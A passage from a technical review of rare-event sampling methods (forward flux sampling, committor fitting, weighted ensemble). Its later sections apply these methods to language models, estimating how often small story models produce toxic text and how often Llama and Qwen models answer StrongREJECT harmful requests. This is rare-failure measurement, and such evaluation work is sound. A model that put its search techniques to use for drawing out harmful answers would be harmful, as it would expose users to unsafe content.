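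The number of histories grows so quickly that with N interfaces, the method can need up to 2ᴺ − 1 separate sets of trial runs, or 1,023 for ten interfaces. Haji-Akbari avoids this by waiting until each stage has finished, then placing the next interface beyond the most advanced configuration stored so far. No stored configuration can then have skipped that interface, so one set of trial runs per interface is enough. Hall and colleagues describe a similar precaution of spacing the interfaces so widely that the system never crosses two in a single step.

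Haji-Akbari compared ordinary and jumpy forward flux sampling on crystal nucleation in three systems. The ordinary version underestimated the rate by as much as four orders of magnitude. Researchers have since used the jumpy version to study how salt crystals nucleate and how ions pass through membranes.

Unlike the hidden-variable error, which depends on chance, the error from jumps is about the same in every repeat, because each repeat leaves out the same routes. A user could run the calculation 100 times, get nearly the same answer every time, and still be wrong by a factor of 1,000. The user can easily check for jumps by recording the largest change of the coordinate in one step and comparing it with the distance between interfaces.

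How often the user measures the coordinate also matters. In a liquid, particles at the edge of a crystal keep switching between being classified as crystalline and as liquid. *Crystal nucleation of hard spheres using molecular dynamics* (2010) reports that the measured cluster size fluctuated wildly over short times, making it hard to measure the initial flux and the first stage probability. Hussain and Haji-Akbari describe a simulation of ice forming at 230 kelvin in which the calculation did not converge when the largest cluster was measured every 2 femtoseconds, but did when it was measured every picosecond, 500 times less often, because most of the false crossings disappeared. However, the coordinate can change more between less frequent measurements, which makes jumps more likely.

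### Warning signs

Several checks can reveal a poor coordinate before anyone relies on the rate, and most need only data the calculation has already produced.

- Few ancestors survive. Tracing each successful path back to the first interface gives the share f of paths that descend from each original crossing, and 1/Σf² is a rough measure of how many independent origins there are. If 70 of 100 final paths come from one crossing and the other 30 from 30 different ones, the result is about 2, not 31. In van Erp's test, two of five paths picked at random from 166 started from the same crossing, although there were 5,260 to choose from.
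- Repeats disagree by much more than their error bars. Hall and colleagues note that smooth, well-behaved curves can hide this, and that when separate sets of paths keep giving different stage probabilities, the coordinate is usually a poor guide to the committor.
- The answer depends heavily on the length of the starting run, as it did in van Erp's test.
- Configurations at one interface have unequal prospects. With 20 trial runs from each and an average success probability of 0.1, chance alone gives the number of successes a variance of 1.8. If half the configurations are dead ends and the rest succeed with a probability of 0.2, the variance is 5.6.
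- Progress gets harder when it should get easier. Past the barrier, the chance of reaching B should rise towards 1. If it stays low where the system should already be on its way down, the coordinate may not be following the transition.

None of these checks is conclusive. If the promising configurations are so rare that no repeat has stored one, the repeats may agree and each interface may look uniform. The best protection is a good sample at the first interface. *Contour forward flux sampling* (2019) explains that when the hidden variable changes slowly within state A, the remedy is a longer starting simulation, which need not store more configurations. A thousand crossings taken in quick succession may all have the same value of the hidden variable. Hall and colleagues therefore recommend leaving enough time between stored crossings for the system to lose its memory of the last one. The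 initial flux should still count all the first crossings, stored or not.

For systems that obey detailed balance, another check is to study the transition in both directions. Hall and colleagues did this for the solidification of Ni₃Al, an alloy of nickel and aluminium, using data from transition interface sampling with replica exchange. The coordinate was the size of the largest solid cluster. Paths that began in the liquid implied that a cluster of 350 atoms had less than a 10% chance of growing into a solid. Paths that began in the solid implied that clusters of 350 to 400 atoms had about an even chance of melting. These estimates conflict, so the paths did not yet represent the transition properly, and the researchers could not calculate a rate.

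The same coordinate had worked well for a simpler liquid of identical round particles, where transition interface sampling and forward flux sampling gave nucleation rates that agreed to within a factor of about 2.5, inside the error bars. In the alloy, clusters of equal size differ in how crystalline they are and in how the two kinds of atom are arranged, and solidification can follow several routes that differ in these respects. The researchers learned this by analysing the paths they had already collected, even though those paths were not good enough to give a rate.

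## Recovering the reaction coordinate from sampled paths

Researchers can use the complete transitions from a calculation to identify variables that the progress coordinate left out. Morelli, Tănase-Nicola and colleagues did this for the two-gene switch described earlier in *Reaction coordinates for the flipping of genetic switches* (2007). They collected flips with forward flux sampling, again using the difference in protein numbers as the progress coordinate, and then measured the committor of each configuration along the paths with 100 test runs.

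### Which variables predict a flip

A good reaction coordinate for the exclusive switch has to include the state of its control site, which holds only one pair of proteins at a time. If the difference in protein numbers were enough on its own, it would be nearly the same in all the transition states, where the committor is 0.5. But the difference depended on which pair was on the site. With a pair of B there, the switch reached an even chance of flipping while A proteins still outnumbered B proteins on average, whereas with a pair of A there, B had to outnumber A.

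Morelli and colleagues also looked for an effect of pairing, or how many of the proteins had joined into pairs. They plotted the paths in many ways and found that pairing added almost nothing to the prediction. To study the two processes separately, they changed the speed of each by multiplying its forward and reverse rates by the same factor, which kept the balance between the two directions unchanged.

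| Exclusive switch | Pair on the control site in transition states from A to B | Paths from A to B and from B to A |
|---|---|---|
| Standard speeds | Usually B | Different |
| Pairing 50 times slower | Usually B | Different |
| Binding to the site 100 times faster | A and B about equally often | Nearly the same |

With fast binding, the pair on the site changes many times during a flip, so the protein numbers largely determine which pair is likely to be there. At standard binding speeds, the site and the protein numbers change at similar rates, and neither determines the other. Theories of barrier crossing are hard to apply here because they usually assume one slow coordinate and treat everything else as fast noise.

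Slower pairing left the transition states the same but made flips rarer, because a new protein that takes longer to find a partner is more likely to decay before finding one. A process can therefore strongly affect the rate without belonging in the reaction coordinate.

Because the system lacks detailed balance, flips from A to B pass through different configurations than flips from B to A. Sampling flips in one direction therefore provides little data on the configurations visited in the other, and a reaction coordinate fitted to one set may be poor for the other.

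Forward and backward paths also differed in the general switch. Changing the speed of pairing or binding changed the flipping rate but hardly changed the paths. The control site of this switch can hold both pairs, so a pair that falls off can return at once and the switch loses little progress toward flipping.

### Committor values from a staged run

Test runs are expensive, because each one has to continue until it reaches A or B. Borrero-Quintana and Escobedo (2007), in *Reaction Coordinates And Transition Pathways Of Rare Events Via Forward Flux Sampling*, listed the choice of an adequate progress coordinate among the main challenges of the method. Allen and colleagues describe the solution that these two researchers developed, which takes committor values from trial runs that the calculation has already made:

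committor of a configuration = (fraction of its trial runs that succeed) × (mean committor of their end points)

Suppose a user launches 10 trial runs from one configuration. Two reach the next interface, at end points with committors of 0.3 and 0.5, and the other eight return to A. The fraction of successes is 0.2 and the mean committor of the end points is 0.4, so the configuration's estimated committor is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.

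The calculation works backwards from B. A successful trial run from the last interface ends in B, where the committor is 1, so the committor of each configuration at that interface is the fraction of its trial runs that succeed. These values then give the committors at the previous interface, and so on back to the first. This requires no further simulation, only a record of which configuration each trial run started from.

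The individual estimates are rough. If each trial run from the configuration above has a 0.2 chance of success, there is an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that all ten fail and the estimate is zero. In the example above, one more success with an end-point value of 0.4 would have raised the estimate from 0.08 to 0.12. But a calculation produces many such estimates, and fitting a smooth function to all of them averages out much of the noise.

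The formula was derived for branched growth, where every stored configuration gets the same number of trial runs. Allen and colleagues expect a similar approach to work for the other variants. In direct forward flux sampling, the user picks starting points at random, so some stored configurations may get no trial runs and therefore have no estimate.

### Fitting by least squares

The next step is to turn these values into a coordinate. The user chooses some candidate variables q₁, q₂, …, such as the protein numbers and the state of the control site, and fits the committor with a formula of the form

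committor ≈ β₀ + Σ βᵢqᵢ + Σ Aᵢⱼqᵢqⱼ

Least squares fits the formula's coefficients, β and A, to the estimated committors. The fitted formula becomes the progress coordinate for a new calculation, with interfaces that lie closer to surfaces of equal committor. In tests that included a genetic switch and a simple model of a folding protein, one round of fitting was enough.

Hussain and Haji-Akbari warn that the fit is accurate only if the transition pathway is fairly flat in the space of the chosen variables. The formula can also give values below 0 or above 1, which are impossible for a probability.

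Least squares also gives little weight to errors in small committors. Predicting 0.001 when the true value is 0.00001 is wrong by a factor of 100, but it adds only about 0.000001 to the sum of squares. Predicting 0.55 instead of 0.5 adds 0.0025, about 2,500 times as much. The fit therefore depends mostly on configurations near the transition state and little on those in the early stages, where a staged calculation most needs to distinguish promising configurations from hopeless ones.

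### Fitting by likelihood

Peters and Trout (2006), in *Obtaining reaction coordinates by likelihood maximization*, developed a way to fit a coordinate directly to the outcomes of shooting moves. It doesn't require an estimate of the committor at each configuration, so a single shot from each can be enough. Peters, Beckham and Trout (2007), in *Extensions to the likelihood maximization approach for finding reaction coordinates*, added a version that scores half-trajectories against the committor. The committor takes the form

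p = 1/(1 + exp(−r))

where r is a combination of the candidate variables. This always gives a value between 0 and 1. At r = 0 the committor is 0.5, and raising r by 1 multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

Each shot is like the toss of a biased coin that lands on B with probability p. A formula's likelihood is the probability it gives to all the observed outcomes together, which is the product of p for every shot that reached B and 1 − p for every shot that reached A. The best formula is the one with the highest likelihood.

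Suppose four shots start from configurations of the genetic switch with equal numbers of A and B proteins. Two start with a pair of B proteins on the control site and reach state B, and the other two start with a pair of A proteins there and reach state A. A formula that ignores the site gives every shot a committor of 0.5, so its likelihood is 0.5⁴, or 0.06. A formula that predicts 0.8 for the first two shots and 0.2 for the others fits better, with a likelihood of 0.8⁴, or 0.41.

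Adding a variable can never lower the best likelihood, even if the variable is irrelevant, so the method needs a rule for when to stop adding them. Peters and Trout used the Bayesian information criterion, under which an extra coefficient is justified only if it multiplies the likelihood by at least the square root of the number of shots, or about 32 for 1,000 shots.

Peters and Trout tested the method on the formation of a new phase in the Ising model, a grid of magnetic spins that point up or down. The usual coordinate is the size of the growing cluster, but they found that its surface area also matters. A larger surface made clusters more stable in two dimensions and less stable in three. *Nonlinear reaction coordinate analysis in the reweighted path ensemble* (Lechner, Rogal and colleagues, 2010) later extended the approach to nonlinear coordinates, which a weighted sum of variables cannot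 represent.

### Machine-guided path sampling

In all these methods, the researcher collects data and then fits a coordinate. *Machine-guided path sampling to discover mechanisms of molecular self-organization* (Jung, Covino and colleagues, 2023) combined the two steps, so that the estimate of the committor guides the collection of further paths as it improves. The estimate comes from a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers, which calculates r from a description of the molecules. Training maximises the likelihood described above.

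The algorithm starts from an existing transition path and repeats four steps:

1. Choose a shooting point on the current path, with a preference for points that the network places near the transition state. The chance of choosing a point is proportional to 1/(r² + γ²), and a larger γ spreads the choices more widely along the path.
2. Make a two-way shot from that point with new velocities. The acceptance rule corrects for the uneven choice of points.
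3. Compare the recent number of successes with the number the network predicted. A shot from a point with committor p should succeed with probability 2p(1 − p).
4. Retrain the network on all the shots so far if the prediction was poor. Otherwise leave it unchanged, which helps to prevent it from fitting noise.

The probability in step 3 is twice the one given earlier for two-way shooting because, in a reversible system, either of the two runs can be the one that reaches B. Its maximum is 50%, at the transition state.

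The algorithm uses a higher learning rate when the network's prediction is further off. If the network predicts 40 successes and 20 occur, the algorithm multiplies the learning rate by (1 − 20/40)² = 0.25. If 38 occur, the factor is 0.0025, and the algorithm skips training when the factor is below a set threshold.

A trained network is hard to interpret, so the researchers reduced it to a short formula. They shuffled the values of one input at a time among the configurations and measured how much worse the predictions became. They then applied symbolic regression to the inputs that mattered most. This method searches many possible formulas, rewarding a good fit and penalising each extra mathematical operation.

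| System | Main variables in the formula |
|---|---|
| Six kinds of ion pair forming in water | Distance between the ions, their size, arrangement of water around the positive ion |
| Crystals of water and methane | Temperature, amount of water on the crystal's surface, number of one type of water cage |
| A folding polymer | Energy, degree of crystalline order |
| Two Mga2 protein helices joining in a membrane | Two points of contact between the helices |

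For lithium and chloride ions, the predicted and observed numbers of successes agreed after 500 iterations. The method produced paths about ten times faster than conventional transition path sampling. Jung and colleagues checked the network on 1,000 configurations it had not trained on by launching 500 runs from each. The predicted committors matched the measured ones. They adapted the network to five other ion pairs by retraining only its last layer, with 1,000 new shots for each pair.

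The gain was larger for the Mga2 helices. An ordinary simulation equivalent to more than six months of computing had produced no separations, while path sampling produced nearly 4,000 in 20 days on a supercomputer. The paths formed two groups, which differed in the end at which the helices first touched. For the methane crystals, the network learned from 2,225 paths collected in earlier work, so this test did not measure a gain in sampling speed. It did show that the mechanism changed with temperature. Only the size of the cluster determined whether it grew at low temperature, but its crystal structure also mattered at higher temperature.

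Jung and colleagues suggest that the approach could work outside chemistry wherever the present state at least partly determines the outcome and a researcher can run the process repeatedly, even if only forward in time. A process that only runs forward would need a different way of collecting paths, because two-way shooting relies on reversibility.

As with ordinary transition path sampling, the rate must be calculated separately. If every run begins from one fixed state, the committor at that state is the probability of success, but the learned estimate of it would be unreliable. The algorithm shoots from points on successful paths, with a bias toward those near the transition state, so an estimate of 0.00001 at the start would rest largely on extrapolation.

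### Learned committors that lead to a rate

*Following the Committor Flow* (2025) describes a method for calculating a rate constant from a learned committor. It begins with a guessed path and uses biased simulations to sample configurations. A network trained on these configurations then estimates the committor, which gives better paths for the next round of sampling. The rounds repeat until the committor and the paths stop changing. For diffusive motion that obeys detailed balance, the rate depends on how steeply the committor rises, averaged over the Boltzmann distribution, so an error in the committor carries over into the rate.

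*Learning collective variables that respect permutational symmetry* (2025) instead learns a committor in a simplified model with only a few variables and uses it as the progress coordinate for forward flux sampling. As with any progress coordinate in that method, errors in the learned committor do not in principle bias the estimated rate.

Both methods assume that the variables given to the network are enough to determine the chance of success. If the variables leave out something important, two systems with the same values can have different chances of success depending on their history, and the committor is no longer well defined in those variables. *Reactive Flux Matching* (2026) presents a way to learn a coordinate from successful paths without assuming that the system is memoryless. For a system with detailed balance, this coordinate equals the logarithm of the odds of success, which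 is r above.

### Variational path sampling

Another way to use the committor is to push the system towards B. Singh, Das and Limmer (2025), in *Variational Path Sampling of Rare Dynamical Events*, review a method that adds an artificial control force, so that a rare transition happens in practically every run, and then corrects for the force. For each run, let D be the logarithm of the run's probability with the force divided by its probability without it. If every run with the force goes from A to B within a time τ, the natural rate constant k satisfies

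kτ = average of exp(−D) ≥ exp(−average of D)

Here kτ is the small probability that a system starting in A makes the transition within τ. The equality holds for any force that makes every run succeed, but a few unusual runs can dominate the average of exp(−D), which makes it hard to measure. The expression on the right needs only an ordinary average and gives a lower limit on the rate. The method adjusts the force to make this limit as high as possible.

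Suppose half the runs have D = 8 and half have D = 12. The average of D is 10, so the lower limit is exp(−10), or 0.000045. The exact value is the average of exp(−8) and exp(−12), or 0.00017, nearly four times higher. If a better force gave every run the same D, the lower limit would equal the exact value.

The time-dependent committor is the probability of reaching B in the time that remains. The best possible force pushes the system in the direction in which the logarithm of this committor rises fastest, so learning the force and learning the committor are the same problem.

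The method doesn't need detailed balance. Singh and colleagues describe its use on a pair of linked particles in a fluid of self-propelled particles. As the self-propulsion grew stronger, the pair switched from a collapsed to an extended shape up to 20 times more often. They also cite comparisons in which the method outperformed forward flux sampling. Finding a good force can still be difficult in complex systems, because the estimates used to adjust it are noisy and it is unclear how best to build it from a few variables.

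### Generators of transition paths

Some recent methods focus on producing paths. Du, Plainer and colleagues (2024), in *Doob's Lagrangian*, trained a model of where the system is likely to be at each moment between a fixed starting point and a fixed end point. The model meets both endpoint conditions by design, so training doesn't involve simulating trajectories that fail to reach the end point.

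A path can reach the end point and still be unrealistic. In *Stochastic Control Policies for Robust Molecular Transition Path Sampling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that for alanine dipeptide, a common 22-atom test molecule, the paths from Doob's Lagrangian collapsed towards a simple geometric connection between the end points. They prefer to run molecular dynamics with a learned control force, and they added randomness to the force to make training more reliable. Over nine training repeats, this raised the average share of runs that reached the target from 46% to 70–73%, depending on how they added the randomness. For a small 711-atom protein, the share rose from 29% to about 36%.

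These percentages are success rates with the control force switched on, so they don't measure how often the molecule makes the transition naturally. Estimating that would require weighting each run by its probability without the force, as variational path sampling does.

| Method | What it produces | Rate constant |
|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | Paths and a committor | Needs a separate calculation |
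| *Following the Committor Flow* | Paths and a committor | Yes, from the committor |
| *Learning collective variables that respect permutational symmetry* | A committor and paths | Yes, from forward flux sampling |
| Singh and colleagues | A control force and paths | Yes, as a lower limit that the best force makes exact |
| Du and colleagues | Paths between fixed end points | Needs a separate calculation |
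| Liu and colleagues | A control force and paths | Needs a separate calculation |

### When the first successes share a route

Methods that learn from sampled outcomes need some successes. If every shot ends in A, the formula with the highest likelihood predicts a committor of zero everywhere. Likewise, if no path in a staged run reaches B, the backward calculation has no successful end points to start from.

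If the few available successes all follow one route, the learned coordinate describes that route and directs further sampling there, which produces more successes of the same kind. Liu and colleagues report this problem in methods that train a control force on a stored collection of earlier runs. A poor initial collection keeps the training in a narrow region, and the result depends heavily on the network's random initialization.

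Their own results show that reliable success does not guarantee variety. Alanine dipeptide has two routes between the states they studied. The averages and spreads they report imply the following results for the nine repeats:

| Control force | Average share of runs reaching the target | Repeats that found both routes | One route | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added randomness | 46% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
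| Randomness added directly to the force | 70% | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Randomness added inside the network | 73% | 7 | 2 | 0 |

Adding randomness directly to the force made success much more dependable, but seven of the nine repeats still found only one route.

The usual checks can fail to detect a missing route. Suppose a control force sends every run along a route that carries 10% of natural transitions. All the runs succeed, and D may be nearly the same in each, which normally indicates an accurate result, but the calculated rate is ten times too low. Testing a learned committor on new configurations won't reveal the missing routes either if those configurations all come from paths along the same route.

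A single forward flux calculation with a learned coordinate can also miss the other route. A coordinate trained on one route may give low values to configurations far along another, so few of them reach the middle interfaces and the calculation rarely stores them. The missing route then has the same effect as the hidden variable in the Trp-cage section.

Allen and colleagues doubted whether optimising a coordinate could work for two routes at once. The exact committor would work for both, because it gives the chance of success from every configuration, whichever route it lies on, but it is hard to learn in regions that no path has visited. For this reason, Jung and colleagues start some shots away from the estimated transition state, which helps a path move to another route. However, their shooting points always lie on the current path, so a route far from it can remain undiscovered.

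A user can reduce the risk by training on several independent series of paths together and by leaving some later runs unguided by the learned coordinate. If those runs succeed where the learned committor predicts failure, the model is incomplete, and their paths can be used to correct it.

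## Rare outputs of language models: two tests of the methods

A language model that continues a fixed prompt is convenient for testing these methods. Its state is the text so far, which is easy to copy, and every run starts from the same prompt. The prompt corresponds to state A, and all finished texts with some rare property make up state B. The committor of an unfinished text is the probability that the model will complete it into a text with that property.

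Two studies from 2026 took this approach. One adapted transition path sampling and the other adapted weighted ensemble. In both, direct sampling took little enough compute to provide a comparison.

### Transition path sampling on children's stories

Dorman and colleagues worked with TinyStories-8M, a model of about 8 million parameters trained on simple children's stories. Each text continued the prompt "Once upon a time, in a big forest, there lived a rhinoc" for 100 tokens. The researchers looked for extreme values of two properties. One was the log-probability, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole continuation. The other was the automated readability index:

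index = 4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43

Text with an index of 1 suits a child of five or six, and text with an index of 14 suits a university student. A story with four characters per word and eight words per sentence has an index of 1.4. A very high index is a kind of failure in a model meant to write for small children. The researchers capped the index at 15, because rare texts with much higher values made the sampling reject nearly every change.

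To make a new text, they cut the current one at a random token and let the model write the rest again. This is a forward shot, as in the one-way shooting described for the ions. The new text replaces the old one with probability

acceptance = min[1, exp(b × (new score − old score))]

where the score is the index or the log-probability, and b sets the strength of the bias. With b = 0.5, a text that scores two points lower than the current one has a 37% chance of acceptance, while a text with a higher score always replaces it. A negative b favours low scores.

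The rule is simple because the model generates each new ending with the probability that the ending should have, so the model's probabilities cancel. The rule needs no length factor because all texts have the same length. A researcher can apply it to any model that can continue a given text, without access to the model's internals or token probabilities.

After many steps, each text appears with a probability proportional to

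(its probability under the model) × exp(b × score)

Here the bias makes high scores more common but excludes no text, whereas the sampling of ion pairs rejected every path that failed to reach B. A series of increasingly strong biases serves the same purpose as the interfaces in the other methods.

This works only if the score can take many values. If every ordinary text scores 0 and every rare one scores 1, the bias is the same for all ordinary texts, and the first success has to come by chance. Dorman and colleagues suggest using a graded score instead in such cases, for example the number of words that suggest a text may be unsafe.

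### Recombining the biased samples

A biased sample contains too many extreme texts, so the researchers have to correct for the bias. Suppose that 90% of a model's texts score 0, 9.99% score 1 and 0.01% score 2, and that the bias multiplies a text's weight by 100 for every point. The relative weights of the three groups become 0.9, 9.99 and 1, so about 84 of every 1,000 texts in the biased sample score 2, compared with one in 10,000 in a direct sample. Dividing the number of texts in each group by 1, 100 and 10,000 restores the original proportions.

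A factor of 10,000 per point would be too strong. A sample of 1,000 texts would probably contain none that score 0, and the corrected estimate of the share that score 2 would then be 0.1%, ten times too high. The solution is to combine samples taken at several bias strengths, close enough together that neighbouring samples overlap.

Dorman and colleagues combined theirs with the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio, or MBAR, which chemists use to calculate free energies. Let Z(b) be the average of exp(b × score) over the texts that the model would write without any bias. A sample with bias b then contains each text too often by a factor of exp(b × score)/Z(b). If a fraction aₖ of the pooled texts comes from the sample with bias bₖ, each text in the pool gets the weight

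weight = 1 / Σ aₖ × exp(bₖ × score)/Z(bₖ)

The values of Z are unknown at first, but each is an average over the model's texts, so we can estimate it from the pooled sample. This gives one equation for each bias strength, and a computer solves the equations together. The probability of any range of scores is then the weighted share of texts in that range.

### Equal budgets and an extended tail

For each property, the researchers used ten positive and ten negative values of b. They started with weak biases and strengthened them step by step, so that each stage began from a text already fairly typical of that stage. They produced 400,000 texts at each value, or about 8 million in total. A random cut falls halfway through the text on average, so each new text required only about 50 new tokens, or about 400 million in all. They added 200,000 direct samples of 100 tokens each, bringing the total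 to 420 million. Direct sampling alone produced 4.2 million complete texts with the same number of tokens.

Before combining the samples, they made several checks. They discarded the first 10% of each series, which might still depend on its starting text. They also compared independent series at the same bias with the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which for long series is roughly

1 + (variance of the series averages) / (average variance within a series)

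A value near 1 means all the series cover the same range of scores. The researchers rejected every bias with a value of 1.1 or more, which left about 7 million texts. They also checked that neighbouring samples overlapped enough for MBAR to work.

Direct sampling left many parts of the tails empty. The combined sample covered the whole range and reached probability densities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could. The readability of the direct samples stayed within the range of the training stories, while that of the biased samples went well beyond it. On four other prompts, with half as many steps, the biased method reached further in seven of the eight tails.

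In one of the extreme texts, a character's name was the syllable "ru" repeated dozens of times. The name counts as one word, which raises the number of characters per word, but neither this text nor the other extreme ones were advanced prose. The model still gave these texts a fairly high probability, and Dorman and colleagues suggest that it falls back on repetition when it leaves the range of its training data. The rate alone would not have revealed this behavior, which also shows that a text can reach a rare score in a way the score's designers didn't have in mind.

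### The error that remains

To check whether the series had run long enough, Dorman and colleagues compared the final estimates with those from the first half of each series. Most changed little, but in the far tails some changes were nearly as large as the estimates themselves. They conclude that the far-tail estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude but could still change substantially. Direct sampling found no texts in the far tails, so it can't be used to check these estimates.

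The changes were also about as large as the uncertainty shown by the confidence intervals, or slightly smaller. Running more series in parallel would narrow the intervals but would not remove the effect of stopping each series too early, so the researchers recommend longer series.

Progress is slow partly because forward shots alone rarely change the beginning of a text. A random cut affects the tenth token of a 100-token text only about 10% of the time, and when it does, the rewritten text is usually too ordinary to pass the acceptance rule. For similar reasons, series with a strong bias towards a high readability index often became stuck in repetitive texts.

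Backward shots solve this problem for molecules, but a model that generates text from left to right can't make them. Dorman and colleagues propose using models that can fill in the text between a fixed beginning and end. They also suggest exchanging texts between series with different biases, as the replica-exchange methods do with paths.

### Weighted ensemble on toxic stories

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* describes a test on a larger model from the same family, TinyStories-33M. The rare event was a toxic story, defined as one that scored above a set threshold on a separate program for detecting toxic language. Each walker was an unfinished story with a weight. At regular checkpoints, the researchers sorted the stories into bins and gave every occupied bin about the same number of walkers. The original model generated all the text.

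The toxicity score, an obvious progress coordinate, is of little use for the first few words of a story, because two openings may both look harmless although one is much more likely to turn toxic. The researchers therefore started with the model's internal representations, which are lists of numbers that the network computes for each token. Other studies had found that these can carry early signs of how a response will end. A clustering program put stories with similar representations in the same bin. At a later checkpoint, the eighth in the best versions, the researchers switched to bins based on the toxicity score.

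The main test used a prompt about a girl who finds a huge old cabinet in the living room. Each calculation used 14,336 walkers. Direct sampling of 1,048,576 stories gave a reference probability of 0.0000124. The gain in the table is the number of stories direct sampling needs for a given error, divided by the number weighted ensemble needs. The last row follows from the formulas for direct sampling.

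| Bins | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Runs that gave zero | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, average over all tokens, then score | 0.0000129 | 0.0000200 | 3% | 2.16 |
| Layer 3 and final layer, latest token, then score | 0.0000125 | 0.0000207 | 6% | 2.02 |
| Layer 3, latest token, then score | 0.0000119 | 0.0000293 | 9% | 1.01 |
| Score only | 0.0000186 | 0.0000479 | 6% | 0.38 |
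| Random | 0.0000214 | 0.0000700 | 91% | 0.18 |
| Direct sampling with 14,336 stories | 0.0000124 | 0.0000294 | 84% | 1 |

With the best bins, nearly every run found toxic stories, while five out of six direct calculations of the same size would find none. Yet precision improved only about twofold, so estimating the probability to within 10% would take about 3.7 million stories instead of 8 million.

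The row for the score alone shows that a large number of successes does not guarantee a precise estimate. In those runs, 97% of the final walkers were toxic stories, more than with any other bins, but their weights varied so much from run to run that direct sampling would have given a more precise estimate.

With random bins, the few runs that found anything gave estimates about 20 times too high on average, which balanced the many zeros.

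The reference probability is based on only 13 toxic stories, so its relative error is about 28%. Three of the averages lie within 5% of it, but the error in the reference and the spread between runs are each too large to establish agreement that close. The gains come from 40 runs (though the percentages of zero estimates suggest 34) with very uneven results, so the gain of 2.16 is also uncertain. It is the best result from a larger set of coordinates that the researchers tried, and the best of many noisy results tends to be an overestimate.

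The study also compared weighted ensemble with two methods that alter the model's token probabilities to make toxic stories common and then correct for the change. The standard deviation was 0.0000431 for twisted SMC and 0.0000372 for LMTailRisk, compared with 0.0000294 for direct sampling, so on this prompt neither method would have improved on direct sampling for the same number of stories. Unlike weighted ensemble, both also require a preparatory stage to learn the altered probabilities.

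### Why the best bins have equal committors

The same study derives a formula for the variance that explains much of the table. With a large number of walkers N, the variance of the estimate is 1/N times a sum over the checkpoints. Each bin at each checkpoint contributes

(probability of the bin)² / (share of the walkers in the bin) × (U + V)

U measures how much the committor of a story in the bin is likely to change before the next checkpoint. V is the variance of the committor among the stories in the bin. The text generated before the first resampling adds another term of the same kind as U.

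V is zero if all the stories in each bin have the same committor, so ideal bins group stories with equal committors. Choosing them does not require estimates of the committors, as long as stories with different committors go in different bins. U remains even with ideal bins, because what the model will write next cannot be known in advance.

Suppose there is one checkpoint, at which 1% of stories have a committor of 0.001 and the others have no chance of becoming toxic. The overall probability is 0.00001. If the two groups have separate bins with half the walkers each, the variance is about 48 times smaller than with direct sampling. If half of the stories that could become toxic are instead placed in the bin with the others, the gain almost disappears, because that large bin then holds half of the total probability of toxicity but has only half of the walkers.

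With more bins, the loss can be greater. If ten bins are occupied and one holds 99% of the probability, that bin gets only a tenth of the walkers, and any promising stories hidden in it add about ten times as much variance as they would in direct sampling. Bins based only on the toxicity score are vulnerable to this at early checkpoints, when promising openings still look harmless. The Trp-cage section describes the same problem, with a hidden variable determining which configurations can continue.

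Random bins reduce the gain most at late checkpoints. By then almost every story is either already toxic or almost certain to stay non-toxic, and randomly copying some stories and dropping others adds about as much variance as direct sampling has in total. Several such steps are enough to reduce the gain to 0.18.

The formula assumes that the bins are fixed in advance, but the clustering program created new bins from the stories in each run. The researchers therefore treat the formula as an approximation for their practical method. The formula also describes the limit of very many walkers, and the large spread between runs shows that 14,336 is a small number for an event this rare.

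### Harmful requests to larger models

The researchers then tested weighted ensemble on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two openly available models with several billion parameters. The prompts came from StrongREJECT, a collection of harmful requests, and the rare event was a harmful answer. Each run used 1,024 walkers, and 10,000 direct samples provided the reference estimate. The table below shows the study's results for three categories with the Llama model. The last column is not from the study but was calculated with the formula for direct sampling.

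| Category | Reference | Weighted ensemble, average of five runs | Spread between runs | Expected spread of direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.23% | 0.52 points | 0.50 points |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 3.19% | 0.76 points | 0.60 points |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% | 0.07 points | 0.16 points |

Weighted ensemble's averages were closer to the reference than those of Twisted SMC and LMTailRisk, and it took less time than either. Twisted SMC found no harmful answer about illegal goods in any of its five runs. But if the spread in this test is a standard deviation, as in the test on toxic stories, weighted ensemble did better than direct sampling only for illegal goods, the rarest of the three.

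The bins also did little to steer the first two calculations toward harmful answers. In the disinformation category, 2.9% of the final walkers were harmful answers, hardly more than the model's natural rate of 2.6%. In the hate and harassment category, 2.3% were harmful, which is below the natural rate.

Five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, and the true spread could easily be twice the measured one. The events are also too common to show why the method is needed, since direct sampling with 1,024 samples would find, on average, 27 harmful answers in the first category and 39 in the second.

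### Reusing the stories for a new event

An evaluator may decide after the calculation that the threshold for a toxic story was too strict. Because each walker's weight reflects the original model, the evaluator can add up the weights of the stories that meet the new definition. The estimate remains unbiased for any definition.

Methods that alter the token probabilities can lose this property. If such a method has learned to produce only stories above the old threshold, it may never produce stories that meet only the new, lower one, and no weighting can restore stories missing from the sample. The researchers tested this on the rhinoceros prompt that Dorman and colleagues used. They ran each method for a toxicity threshold of 5 and then lowered the threshold.

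| Threshold | Reference | Weighted ensemble (layer 4, then score) | Twisted SMC | LMTailRisk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.000044 | 0.000042 | 0.000047 | 0.000045 |
| 4.5 | 0.000066 | 0.000068 | 0.000055 | 0.000053 |
| 4 | 0.000122 | 0.000121 | 0.000077 | 0.000078 |
| 3 | 0.000289 | 0.000285 | 0.000113 | 0.000121 |

At the lowest threshold, the two altered-probability methods found less than half of the true probability. Weighted ensemble stayed within 2%.

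This was an easy case for weighted ensemble because every new event included the old one and was more common. An unrelated event would be harder to estimate. The estimate would still be correct on average, but the bins might have dropped stories that mattered for that event, and the variance could then be larger than with direct sampling.

### Stages over prompts

In both tests the prompt is fixed and only the model's response is random. Other studies from 2026 draw the prompt at random and estimate how often such prompts lead to a rare response. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) presented RareTrap, a method of this kind, to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive responses, which waste computation.

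RareTrap turns a list of 200 random numbers into a prompt of 40 tokens, with the help of a small model that serves only to build prompts. It then works in stages:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts and measure the length of each response.
2. Keep the 100 prompts with the longest responses, and set the next level at the length that separates them from the rest.
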